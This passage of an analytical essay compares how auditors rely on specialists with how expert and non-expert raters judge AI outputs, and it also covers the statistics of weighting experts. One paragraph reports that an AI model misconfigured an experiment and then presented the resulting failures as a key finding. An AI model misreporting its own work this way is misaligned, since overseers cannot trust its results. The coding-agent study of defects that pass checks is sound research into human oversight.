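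The auditor and the auditor's specialist then agree in writing on who will test the data, who will evaluate the assumptions and who will evaluate the method. When the specialist reports back, the auditor checks that the work matches this agreement and that the conclusion fits the other evidence and what the auditor knows about the company. More work is normally necessary if, for example, the report contains disclaimers or an important assumption has no reasonable basis.

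The staff guide says that auditors evaluating a company specialist's work do not have to repeat it or check that it meets every technical rule of the specialist's field. It also says that such work "often is not entirely transparent to the auditor". The international standard, ISA 620, is similar, but adds that auditors must understand the expert's field well enough to set the scope of the work and evaluate the result. Under ISA 620, auditors remain solely responsible for the audit opinion.

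The PCAOB's rules don't count a tax expert as a specialist, because they treat income tax as a specialised area of accounting. A tax expert on the audit therefore comes under the ordinary rules for supervising team members, even if the partner in charge can't follow the analysis. According to O'Reilly's *AU-C 620 Using the Work of an Auditor's Specialist*, the American standard for audits outside the PCAOB's remit does count an expert in complex or unusual tax matters as a specialist.

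### Which steps need the specialist's knowledge

Griffith (2014), in *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates*, interviewed 28 partners and managers from six American audit firms about how auditors divide this work in practice. They averaged 16.6 years of experience. Griffith and a second coder sorted the interviewees' descriptions by who performed each task.

| Task | Who mostly does it | Share of descriptions |
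|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the valuation method | Specialist | 92.6% |
| Evaluating the assumptions | Specialist | 70.3% |
| Checking the model's arithmetic | Specialist | 62.5% |
| Judging the expertise of whoever prepared the valuation | Specialist | 61.1% |
| Testing the data | Audit team | 85.7% |
| Testing the company's controls over the process | Audit team | 80.0% |
| Planning the audit approach | Audit team | 58.8% |

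Auditors mostly check the parts of a specialist's work that they know enough to judge. An auditor who has never calculated a pension obligation can still compare the ages and salaries in the calculation with the company's employment records. Auditors also tend to evaluate assumptions that come from the company's own revenue and cost forecasts, because they know the company better than the specialist does. PCAOB inspectors have found that even these simpler checks are sometimes incomplete, with some auditors testing the financial data behind an estimate but not the employee records or geological data.

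Auditors usually had their own specialist judge whether the company's valuer was competent, which suggests they find certificates and reputation insufficient. But they usually planned the audit approach themselves. One manager described deciding which inputs mattered and having the specialist review only some of those. An audit team that underestimates how much an assumption matters may therefore never ask the specialist to look at it.

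Auditors also have to recognise when they need a specialist. Half of those interviewed used their firm's rules or checklists for this. At one firm, auditors had to use a specialist if halving the value of a client's hard-to-value assets would change the client's pre-tax income by more than the threshold for a material error. Auditors can apply this rule without understanding the valuation. When auditors used their own judgement, they were more likely to call a specialist if they expected the client to struggle with the valuation. A capable client that wanted to inflate a figure might therefore face less scrutiny.

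### What auditors do with the specialist's answer

When auditors call in a specialist, the less expert person still makes the decision, unlike in ordinary escalation. One manager told Griffith that the audit team "has the ownership but not the expertise". Ten of the 28 auditors interviewed described relying on a specialist's work without much review. The interviews suggested that auditors more often adjusted the specialist's work to fit what the team already thought.

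This can happen at several points. The audit team decides what information to give the specialist, and one partner sent a client's valuation report only "after I went through a few drafts". The team also decides which of the specialist's questions reach the client. Finally, 24 of the 28 said that the team edits the specialist's memo. One manager said the edits clarify the wording without changing the result, and auditors do have to make the file clear to inspectors. But someone who doesn't fully understand a reservation is poorly placed to rephrase it.

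Specialists often attach caveats to their conclusions. In one example from the interviews, a client's cost of capital was 9 per cent and the specialist's acceptable range was 10 to 12 per cent, yet the specialist wrote that the resulting discount rate still appeared reasonable. In the valuation at the start of this section, a one-point change in the discount rate changed the value by $24 million. An auditor who reads only the conclusion could miss how much depends on the caveat.

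Griffith tested how caveats from the auditors' own side affected their evaluation of a biased estimate. When auditors thought the client's preparer was less credible, a caveat helped them evaluate the evidence. When they thought the preparer was more credible, they discounted the caveat and judged the biased estimate to be more reasonable.

A later study by the same researcher, *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values* (Griffith, 2019), drew on interviews with 14 valuation specialists as well as 28 auditors. It similarly concluded that auditors use specialists to create "comfort, but not insight". Interviews can't show how often this leads to a wrong figure, but it had serious consequences in at least one case. Wisconsin School of Business' *Auditors* (2017) recounts that in-house specialists at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had documented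 problems in the accounts of the mortgage company New Century Financial. The audit partner ignored them and let the company file its statements uncorrected.

New Century's auditors had a correct warning from specialists, but the person in charge overruled it, so better specialists would not have helped. This problem differs from the one in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where raters accepted false but persuasive arguments.

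Auditors can still respond sensibly to uncertainty they can see. In an experiment in *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions* (2014), auditors were most likely to demand a change to a fair value when its inputs were more subjective and its outcome was also less precise. Auditors find it harder to notice when several plausible assumptions don't fit together. Griffith (2018), in *When Do Auditors Use Specialists' Work to Improve Problem Representations*, argues that recognising such patterns helps auditors find misstatements, but that their limited knowledge of valuation makes the patterns harder to recognise.

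### Judging competence and confidence

The standards let auditors review a specialist's work less closely when the specialist is more skilled. They allow the same for junior auditors' work, so a supervisor who overestimates a junior auditor's knowledge will tend to check too little.

In *Judging Auditors' Technical Knowledge*, Kennedy and Peecher (1997) compared auditors' estimates of what they and their subordinates knew with performance on technical questions, and found that the auditors were overconfident about both. Supervisors had been trained in the same field as their subordinates and had usually done the same job, so judging a valuer or an actuary should be even harder. A subordinate's reputation can also affect how a reviewer reads the work. In Tan and Jamal's (2001) experiment, *Do Auditors Objectively Evaluate Their Subordinates' Work?*, some managers rated a memo higher when they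 knew that a highly regarded subordinate had written it.

Auditors seem to judge their own uncertainty better when the subject is familiar. For *Calibration of Auditors' Probabilistic Judgments* (1982), Tomassini and colleagues asked practising auditors to give ranges for account balances. A well-calibrated person's 50 per cent ranges contain the true balance half the time. In most such experiments people give ranges that are too narrow, but these auditors tended to make theirs too wide, a sign of underconfidence. However, account balances are the core of an auditor's job, so the result is weak evidence of how confident the same people would be in a Level 3 valuation.

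### The chain of review

Several people check an audit before the firm issues its opinion. A junior auditor typically prepares a working paper, a senior and a manager review it, and the engagement partner, who leads the audit, reviews the significant judgements. Under AS 1201, reviewers must evaluate whether the team did and documented the work, whether the work met its objectives and whether the results support the conclusions. Help from other reviewers doesn't reduce the partner's responsibility. Finally, an engagement quality reviewer, an experienced auditor from outside the team, examines the main judgements and must approve the report before the firm can release it.

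Experiments suggest that review by a more senior auditor helps, but not always because of the reviewer's seniority. In *The Effect of the Review Process on Auditors' Judgments*, Trotman and Yetton (1985) had auditors judge the quality of a company's internal controls. A manager's review made the judgements more consistent, but so did having two seniors work together or averaging two seniors' answers. These methods reduce random error but not systematic error.

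Ramsay (1994), in *Senior/Manager Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, used working papers with planted errors to test which errors reviewers catch. Seniors were better at finding mechanical errors, such as documentation slips, and managers were better at finding conceptual ones, such as an unsuitable test. Reviewers at different ranks can therefore complement each other, which gives some support to the chain of review for ordinary audit work, where managers understand the concepts better than their juniors do.

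More senior reviewers of a valuation bring more knowledge of the company, but not necessarily of valuation. One partner described reviewing a specialist's memo as asking "does it make sense to me, what they did". If neither the partner nor the quality reviewer knows enough to spot a bad discount rate, the second approval adds little. The quality reviews can also be poor. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB criticizes EY for quality control issues third time in a row*, the regulator criticized both the testing of estimates and these final reviews.

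### What the inspection figures measure

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year. The results of its 2025 inspections, published in August 2026, were much better than in earlier years. The table gives the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
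|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors have found problems at higher rates in other groups of audits. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reported problems in about half of the audits inspected at eight mid-sized firms in 2024. Inspectors faulted 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

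For the six firms in the table, a deficiency means that the auditor issued its opinion without sufficient evidence. The company's accounts may still be correct, and none of these figures is the share of companies with wrong accounts. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to its management or books.

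Deficient audits rarely have known consequences. Of the 18 deficient EY audits in the 2024 inspections, one led the company to restate its accounts. In that case and one other, the company and EY revised their reports on the company's internal controls. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) lists eight deficient audits and classes none as having an incorrect opinion. Inspectors reviewed 312 audits across all six firms in 2025, and *Audit Insider* (2026), published by the industry body CAQ, counts one restatement.

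Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the inspected audits are not a representative sample either. At EY and KPMG together in 2024, 29 of the 96 audits chosen for risk were deficient (30 per cent), compared with 2 of the other 32 (6 per cent). The headline rates therefore probably overstate how common such deficiencies are across the firms' audits, although inspectors examine only part of each audit and may miss some.

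The rates also don't mainly reflect how well auditors judge specialists' work. In EY's 2024 results, inspectors cited the standard on auditing internal controls 54 times and the one on accounting estimates three times. Problems with testing estimates were more common at BDO and Grant Thornton.

The recent improvement is hard to interpret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical. His CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the four largest firms to between 14 and 17 per cent, not 8, and that the odds of such a large one-year fall by chance were 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced most of its board and cut its budget. Kramer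 suspects that the board removed findings after firms objected, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

The fall from 20 to 8 per cent could mean that audits improved or that inspectors, who are also raters, became less demanding. To tell which, someone would have to give the same audit files to inspectors working to the old and the new standards. Without that comparison, the fall is weak evidence that auditors' judgement has improved.

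### Whether managed reliance works

The argument for auditors' methods is that they split a hard judgement into parts. An auditor who can't choose a discount rate can still test the data, look for conflicts of interest and compare the result with the rest of the accounts, while someone qualified examines the method. Companies have used this approach on a large scale for decades.

*Auditors' Use of In-House Specialists* (Barr-Pulliam, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in inspection data from 2006 to 2018, audits that used in-house specialists had more process deficiencies but no more restatements. Firms use specialists more for large clients and complex estimates, where deficiencies are more likely anyway. The results don't settle whether specialists helped, because they may have kept these difficult audits from ending in more misstated accounts, or errors in complex estimates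 may seldom come to light.

The number of restatements doesn't show which of these explanations is right. If 1 per cent of audited accounts contain a material valuation error and a quarter of those errors eventually surface, there will be 2.5 restatements per 1,000 sets of accounts. The number is the same if 5 per cent contain an error and one error in 20 surfaces, so auditors could be wrong five times as often without being corrected any more often.

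Auditors may not get the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. They find out fairly promptly whether a customer paid a bill, but may never find out whether a brand was really worth $143 million, since the company may never sell it. Inspectors' comments provide some feedback, but mostly teach auditors what a well-documented file looks like.

The sceptics are therefore right about auditors' final verdicts on hard valuations, because nobody has measured well how accurate those verdicts are. Their objection is weaker for the separate steps, many of which have answers that an auditor can check, and for estimates whose outcomes later become known. An insurer eventually pays its claims and a lender finds out which borrowers default, so auditors can compare past estimates with what happened, which is called a look-back analysis. One bad outcome doesn't prove that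 an estimate was unreasonable, but repeated errors in the company's favour are evidence of bias that an auditor can see without actuarial training.

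## What expertise changes when people rate AI outputs

Researchers can test how expertise affects ratings of AI outputs by giving the same text to a specialist and a lay reader. Audits are harder to study this way, because usually only one team examines a company's accounts. Some of the earliest comparisons between specialist and lay ratings come from machine translation.

### Translators, scientists and skilled outsiders

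In 2018 researchers at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Antonio Toral and colleagues reassessed the claim later that year by having professional translators and non-experts rank the same translations. The professionals agreed with each other more often and distinguished more clearly between human and machine translations. When the test included only articles originally written in Chinese, the system's translations ranked below the human ones.

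In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google made a larger comparison using leading systems from WMT, an annual translation competition. Crowd workers had already scored these systems. Professional translators, who saw whole documents and marked each error, ranked the systems quite differently and clearly preferred human translations to all of them. Some automatic measures of quality did better than the crowd workers. WMT has since moved from simple scores to having annotators mark errors.

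In 2023, David Rein and colleagues tested how much expertise helps in science using GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer by searching the web. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65 per cent correctly, or 74 per cent excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average, but they scored 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

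These people answered questions rather than rating answers, but their scores suggest how well raters would do if they checked an AI model's choice by working out the answer themselves. Suppose a rater approves the model's option only if it matches their own, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options. The non-expert then passes 34 per cent of right answers and flags 78 per cent of wrong ones. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.12, barely above the 1 expected from random flagging. The specialist passes 65 per cent and flags 88 per cent, a sum of 1.53. Correcting the non-expert's verdicts for known error rates would multiply any sampling error by about 8, compared with about 2 for the specialist. The non-expert might do better than this with a good explanation from the model, or worse with a persuasive wrong one.

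OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model had outscored people with PhDs on the hardest part of GPQA. Leading models now answer more than 90% of those questions correctly, so the test no longer separates the best models well. Its human scores are still useful because they show how little half an hour of searching helped intelligent people outside their field.

### The same raters on familiar and very familiar topics

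Specialists and crowd workers differ in knowledge, but they may also differ in pay, effort and how they understand the instructions. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) limited these other differences by using largely the same people in both conditions. Its five raters, four of whom had PhDs, judged reports that AI research tools had compiled from scientific papers.

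In the near-expert condition, four of the five raters picked existing computer-science questions in or near their own field. In the deep-expert condition, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. For each question, they ranked three reports, flagged irrelevant passages, rated how much of the expected answer each report covered, and checked whether the cited sources supported five to eight of each report's central claims. Each set of three took about 90 minutes.

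These reports had no reference answers, so Hwang and colleagues compared the raters with an AI judge. The judge picked the same winner as the near-experts in 65.0 per cent of pairs and as the deep experts in 57.3 per cent. They conclude that an AI judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. That may be true, but with 60 pairs in one condition and 75 in the other, the gap is no larger than its standard error, and the two conditions also used different questions. When identifying irrelevant passages, the judge agreed more with the deep experts (54.7 per cent) than with the near-experts (43.3 per cent).

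A follow-up gave a clearer result. The researchers took the ten questions in each condition on which people and the judge had differed most, and showed the raters 151 disagreements about whether a passage was relevant. The raters could read the judge's reason, where there was one, before choosing to keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective.

In both conditions, raters insisted on their own verdict only 15 to 17 per cent of the time. Near-experts switched to the judge's verdict more often, while deep experts tended to call the disagreement subjective. This contrast was statistically significant, but the test treated the 151 disagreements as independent even though they came from only five people.

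The near-experts may have switched because the judge's reasoning included a point they had missed, or because they didn't know enough to argue with it. The deep experts may have seen that both verdicts were defensible, or may have been reluctant to admit a mistake on their own topic. Without reference answers, we can't tell which explanations are right. Either way, near-experts' verdicts depended more than deep experts' on whether they had seen the AI's reasoning, so an organiser collecting such verdicts should record what raters saw before judging.

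### When qualified raters disagree with each other

Before these tests, the same five raters had judged 600 pairs of reports on randomly assigned questions. Two raters ranked each pair, and they agreed on 55.0 per cent of the pairs. The figure is low partly because it counts ties as disagreements when the other rater chose a winner.

Agreement between raters also depended on which reports they compared. It was 55.3 per cent for the two best systems, which were close in quality, and 73.1 per cent for the best and the worst. The raters and instructions were the same in both cases, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the raters lacked the knowledge to judge the reports. They had to choose between reports of nearly equal merit, and they wanted different things from a report. One rater's preferences closely followed their own scores for relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight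 to whether sources supported the claims.

Experts may not agree with each other when they rate AI outputs. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which six AI models planned and carried out an analysis of gene activity in lung cancer to predict which patients would respond to immunotherapy. Some had access to a package of instructions and tools for medical research, made by the company where the researchers work. Two experts scored 21 outputs from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had produced each one. The intraclass correlation between their scores for overall quality was −0.15, which means that one expert's score gave no useful indication of the other's.

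Yet the two scores for an output differed by only 0.67 points on average. Both facts can hold if the outputs themselves differed little in quality. Suppose each rater's scores stray by about 0.6 points from a view that both share, so that two raters typically differ by about 0.7. If the outputs' real quality varies by only 0.3 points, the correlation is

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.2

and in a sample of 21 it can easily come out below zero. If the outputs vary by 1.5 points, the same two raters reach 0.86. The average scores in the study were 5.11 without the package and 5.50 with it, so most outputs probably seemed fairly good to both experts. Yao and colleagues themselves point out that small samples can produce negative values when outputs vary little. The experts may still have disagreed about something important, but a study in which they also scored some terrible analyses would have shown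 whether they could recognise one.

Four reviewers with biomedical training but no specialist knowledge of this kind of analysis also scored the outputs. For one model, Kimi K2.6, they rated the versions made with the package 1.68 points higher, while the experts saw no difference. Yao and colleagues suggest that the package made the work look better organised without fixing its methods. This fits the idea that people who can't check the work reward presentation, but the comparison is based on three outputs. Nobody checked whether the genes the models proposed predict how patients respond.

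Poorly defined labels can also make raters disagree. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, tests whether AI systems can pose research questions that astronomers later take up. Raters read a question and the abstracts of later papers, then decided whether the papers answered the question, partly addressed it, posed it without resolving it, or did not address it. One non-expert and a professional annotation team each labelled 90 items, and their kappa was 0.17. Each marked 33 items as answered, but often not the same ones. The team marked 24 items as not addressed, while the non-expert marked 9.

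Mao blames the labels, which don't specify how much progress counts as an answer. A test with an AI judge supports this. When Mao replaced the label names with neutral codes and kept the definitions word for word, the judge's new verdicts matched its old ones with a kappa of only 0.57. Repeating the original test unchanged gave kappas of 0.91 and 0.95. The judge had evidently relied on what the names suggested as well as on the definitions, and people may do the same. But the study had only one non-expert and one team, so it can't rule out that the non-expert's limited knowledge of astronomy also mattered.

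Two of the newest AI judges had an agreement score of 0.60 with each other, but each scored only 0.21 with the professional team. An organiser who compared the models only with each other would have thought the labels much more reliable than they were.

### Separating expertise from the scale

To separate these causes, researchers need several experts and several non-experts to rate the same work. If the experts agree with each other but not with the non-experts, the scale is usable and expertise makes a difference. If the experts disagree with each other, the scale is unclear, the outputs are too alike, or the question is a matter of taste.

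Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) used such a design in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Three experts and a larger group of crowd workers rated 200 conversations in which one speaker described a problem and another offered support. People wrote all the supportive replies, but companies ask raters to judge chatbots' replies in much the same way. The raters answered 21 questions from four rating schemes. The median weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.58 among the experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd workers.

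The crowd workers were also more generous, giving higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissed the other speaker's feelings, because it treated a particular trouble as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but others thought it validated the speaker's emotions or showed understanding. In one of the four sets of conversations, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding in 48 per cent of the replies that the experts judged dismissive, while no two experts disagreed in this way.

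Averaging several crowd workers' scores did not close the gap, which means much of their error was systematic. Training a chatbot on these workers' approval would risk teaching it to dismiss people politely.

Agreement also depended on the question. Two of the experts reached a kappa of 0.76 on whether a reply tried to explore the other person's experiences, which usually means that it asked a question, but only 0.26 on whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences. Their expertise was the same in both cases, but the second required them to judge how well one person understood another.

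On six questions that the people who had sought support also answered, their ratings agreed more closely with the crowd workers' than with the experts' (median kappa 0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that the support seekers and crowd workers both rated generously out of politeness. If they didn't, ordinary people are the better raters for a developer who wants to know whether users feel understood, while experts are better for checking whether a reply follows good counselling practice.

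### Supervising a coding agent

Researchers can plant errors to avoid arguments about taste. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python supervise an AI coding agent on six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent's program was correct. In two others, it failed the task's checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, meaning it broke one of the requirements but passed all the checks.

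The participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had been told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They still fixed only 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result.

The researchers used recordings of each session to trace how far people got.

| Step the participant reached | Tasks with a silent defect |
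|---|---|
| Received the faulty program | 71 |
| Did any checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to this task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check, one of them by reading the code.

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. A participant could find the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the balance should then have been zero and wasn't. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, and neither would asking the agent in general terms to check its work. A test with a cancelled charge would look sensible but would also miss it.

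Nearly everyone did some checking, so laziness is not the main explanation. The largest group went wrong in choosing what to check. They had the full list of requirements, but they lacked the skill to guess where this particular program might fail, or didn't realise they needed to. A smaller group misread evidence that was on their screens. In five tasks, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but did not notice what it meant.

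Participants with more programming skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the trend was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The fix rate depended even more on the defects than on the participants, who fixed 75 per cent of the defects in the billing task and 8 per cent in the hardest task. A figure for how well people supervise coding agents therefore means little without a description of the errors.

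People who missed a defect were usually confident that the program met every requirement, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79 per cent). Time spent was a better guide to whether participants had dealt with the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they had and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code, so telling people to take longer might not help.

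After the first three tasks, the researchers showed the participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They recognised more of the defects, although they did not check more often. They may have learned what such defects look like or become suspicious. One participant said that failing a task in the first round "made me think there might be a trap". Someone who supervises an agent at work seldom gets such prompt feedback, and may see many correct programs for each faulty one.

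### What raters can still see inside their own field

Epoch AI's staff judged work that they could do themselves. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a first round in October 2026, the staff gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. They graded the results by the standards they apply to a colleague. The two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and the staff would have rejected or sent back any of that work if a person had submitted it.

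Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A lay reader would see a clear result, while someone who runs such experiments would ask why so many answers were missing. Hong and colleagues also describe a chart by another model, Claude Fable 5.1, which had many examples of Epoch's style to follow. The chart contained too much information to communicate its point, whereas Epoch's designer produced a simple one.

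The staff removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and they now partly automate that step.

Hong's later test included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. No model in the test met Epoch's standard for an employee, so a top benchmark score did not mean that a model could do Epoch's work as well as Epoch's staff expect.

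Epoch's results are the best evidence here that people in the right field can still judge what leading models produce. They don't show how many faults the graders missed, because nobody planted or counted the errors in advance. Epoch's staff also set the standard themselves. Another research group might care less about a cluttered chart, but it would presumably still object if a reported discovery was the result of faulty settings in the experiment.

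### How far reliability falls

The drop depends less on how difficult the subject sounds than on how much raters need to know beyond what the text shows. In the conversations that Kumar and colleagues studied, crowd workers agreed with the experts at 0.70 on whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, which was higher than the agreement between any two experts. On whether a reply dismissed the other speaker's feelings, crowd workers agreed with the experts at only 0.12, while pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.51. Raters can see warmth in the wording, but they have to know that a friendly sentence can be dismissive before they can look for it.

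Raters who lack expertise can lose almost all their reliability when reaching the answer takes specialist knowledge, as the skilled outsiders who attempted GPQA did. The loss is large but not total when raters have the facts but must work out what might be wrong. In the coding study, beginners fixed about a sixth of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed more than half, so even the advanced programmers left many in place.

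Nobody has measured well how much less reliable non-experts are than experts at judging the overall merit of a long report or a research plan. Experts often agree only weakly about such work, especially when the outputs are similar, and a non-expert can hardly agree with experts more consistently than they agree with each other. Low agreement between non-experts and experts could therefore mean that non-experts are much worse judges or nearly as good. Researchers could find out by including outputs with serious, known faults, which experts should mark down whatever their tastes.

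## Whether tests can show which raters to trust

An organiser can test raters on questions whose answers are already known and rely on those who do well. Risk analysts have tried this for decades with expert panels on subjects such as volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. These experts estimate uncertain quantities rather than judge finished work, but their results are the best long-run evidence on whether a good test score predicts performance on other questions.

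### Cooke's classical model

In 1991 Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, published what became known as the classical model for combining experts' estimates. The experts answer the questions of interest and also seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts do not. They answer each question with three numbers. An expert asked how many cases of food poisoning a country will record next year might say 40,000, 60,000 and 100,000. This means the expert sees a 5 per cent chance that the true number is below 40,000, a 50 per cent chance that it is below 60,000, and a 95 per cent chance that it is below 100,000.

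The three numbers create four intervals, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. With ten seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have on average 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true answers in them. The calibration score compares these expected counts with the actual ones. It starts from a statistic that Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out in a form equivalent to

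T = 2 × Σ [count × ln(count / expected count)]

where the sum runs over the four intervals and an empty interval adds nothing. If an expert's counts are 2, 3, 3 and 2, each outer interval adds 2 × ln(2/0.5), or 2.77, and each inner one adds 3 × ln(3/4.5), or −1.22. The sum is 3.11, so T is 6.2. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large through bad luck. Organisers read it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which here gives 0.10.

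| True answers in the four intervals | Misses outside the 90 per cent range | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Going from four misses to six cuts the score by a factor of more than 50. With so few questions, the chi-squared distribution is only a rough approximation. A direct calculation shows that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss four or more questions out of ten only 1.3 per cent of the time, so 0.10 is a lenient score for four misses.

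Experts could avoid misses by giving very wide intervals, so the model also scores informativeness. For each question, the organisers take the smallest range that includes every expert's numbers and the true answer, and extend it by 10 per cent at each end. An expert's score is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the four intervals, where p is the probability the expert gives to an interval and r is the interval's share of the range. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23. The organisers average these scores over the seed questions.

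An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by informativeness. If the expert with the narrow ranges has a calibration score of 0.002 and the one with the wide ranges has 0.10, the products are about 0.002 and 0.023, so the expert with the wide ranges gets eleven times the weight. Calibration usually matters more than informativeness because it varies far more within a panel, often by a factor of thousands. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers choose the cut-off so that the panel's weighted average scores as well as possible on the seed questions.

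### Whether the weights work on new questions

Organisers used the model in 33 studies between 2006 and March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were well calibrated, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*. Colson and Cooke report in a longer analysis, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. In 32 of the 33 studies, weighting the experts produced a better combined score than treating them equally. In 12 studies, one expert received all the weight.

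These comparisons use the same seed questions to choose the weights and to judge the result, which makes the method look more accurate than it is. If 100 people guess at random on ten true-or-false questions, about five of them will get at least eight right, and they will do no better than the others on the next ten. Robert Clemen raised this concern in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) and tested it by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights from the rest and using them to predict the missing answer. The weighted panel did better than the equally weighted panel in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

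Cooke objected that this test is biased against weighting, and Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have done equally well and get equal weight, so the panel gives heads a probability of 0.5. Removing one tail makes the first expert appear four times as likely to be right. The panel then gives heads a probability of 0.68, leaving 0.32 for the tail it has to predict. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so each prediction is biased against the removed result. This is a sound criticism of Clemen's method, though it doesn't show that weights carry over to new questions.

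In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) ran a fairer test on 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each. Cooke set the weights using half of the questions, scored the panel on the other half, then swapped the halves. The weighted panel won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is 0.005, which is still small.

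Colson and Cooke then set the weights on 80 per cent of the seed questions and scored the panel on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted panel had a better combined score than the equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies. Its ranges were about twice as informative, which outweighed a calibration score that averaged only about three-quarters of the other panel's. Someone who needs a usable estimate might accept weaker calibration in exchange for narrower ranges, but an engineer deciding how high to build a dyke might prefer the wider ones. In one study, of San Diego, the weights helped on the questions used to set them but made the panel worse on the others, however the researchers split the questions.

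*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that such comparisons judge the model by its own scoring formula. One result from an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and others avoids this problem. Across 75 million predictions on questions left out of the weighting, the true answer was closer to the weighted panel's middle estimate 74 per cent of the time. But Cooke recalled a 1996 analysis that found no significant difference on this measure. Scores seem to carry over to similar questions, but by much less than 32 wins out of 33 would suggest.

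Seed questions can also be too similar, so that each additional one helps less. Suppose an expert estimates inflation in ten neighbouring countries, and an unexpected oil shock then raises all ten figures. The expert misses ten times because of one surprise, but the calibration score assumes the questions are independent. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5 per cent of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68 per cent. Calleo estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 related seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

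### Reputation as an alternative to testing

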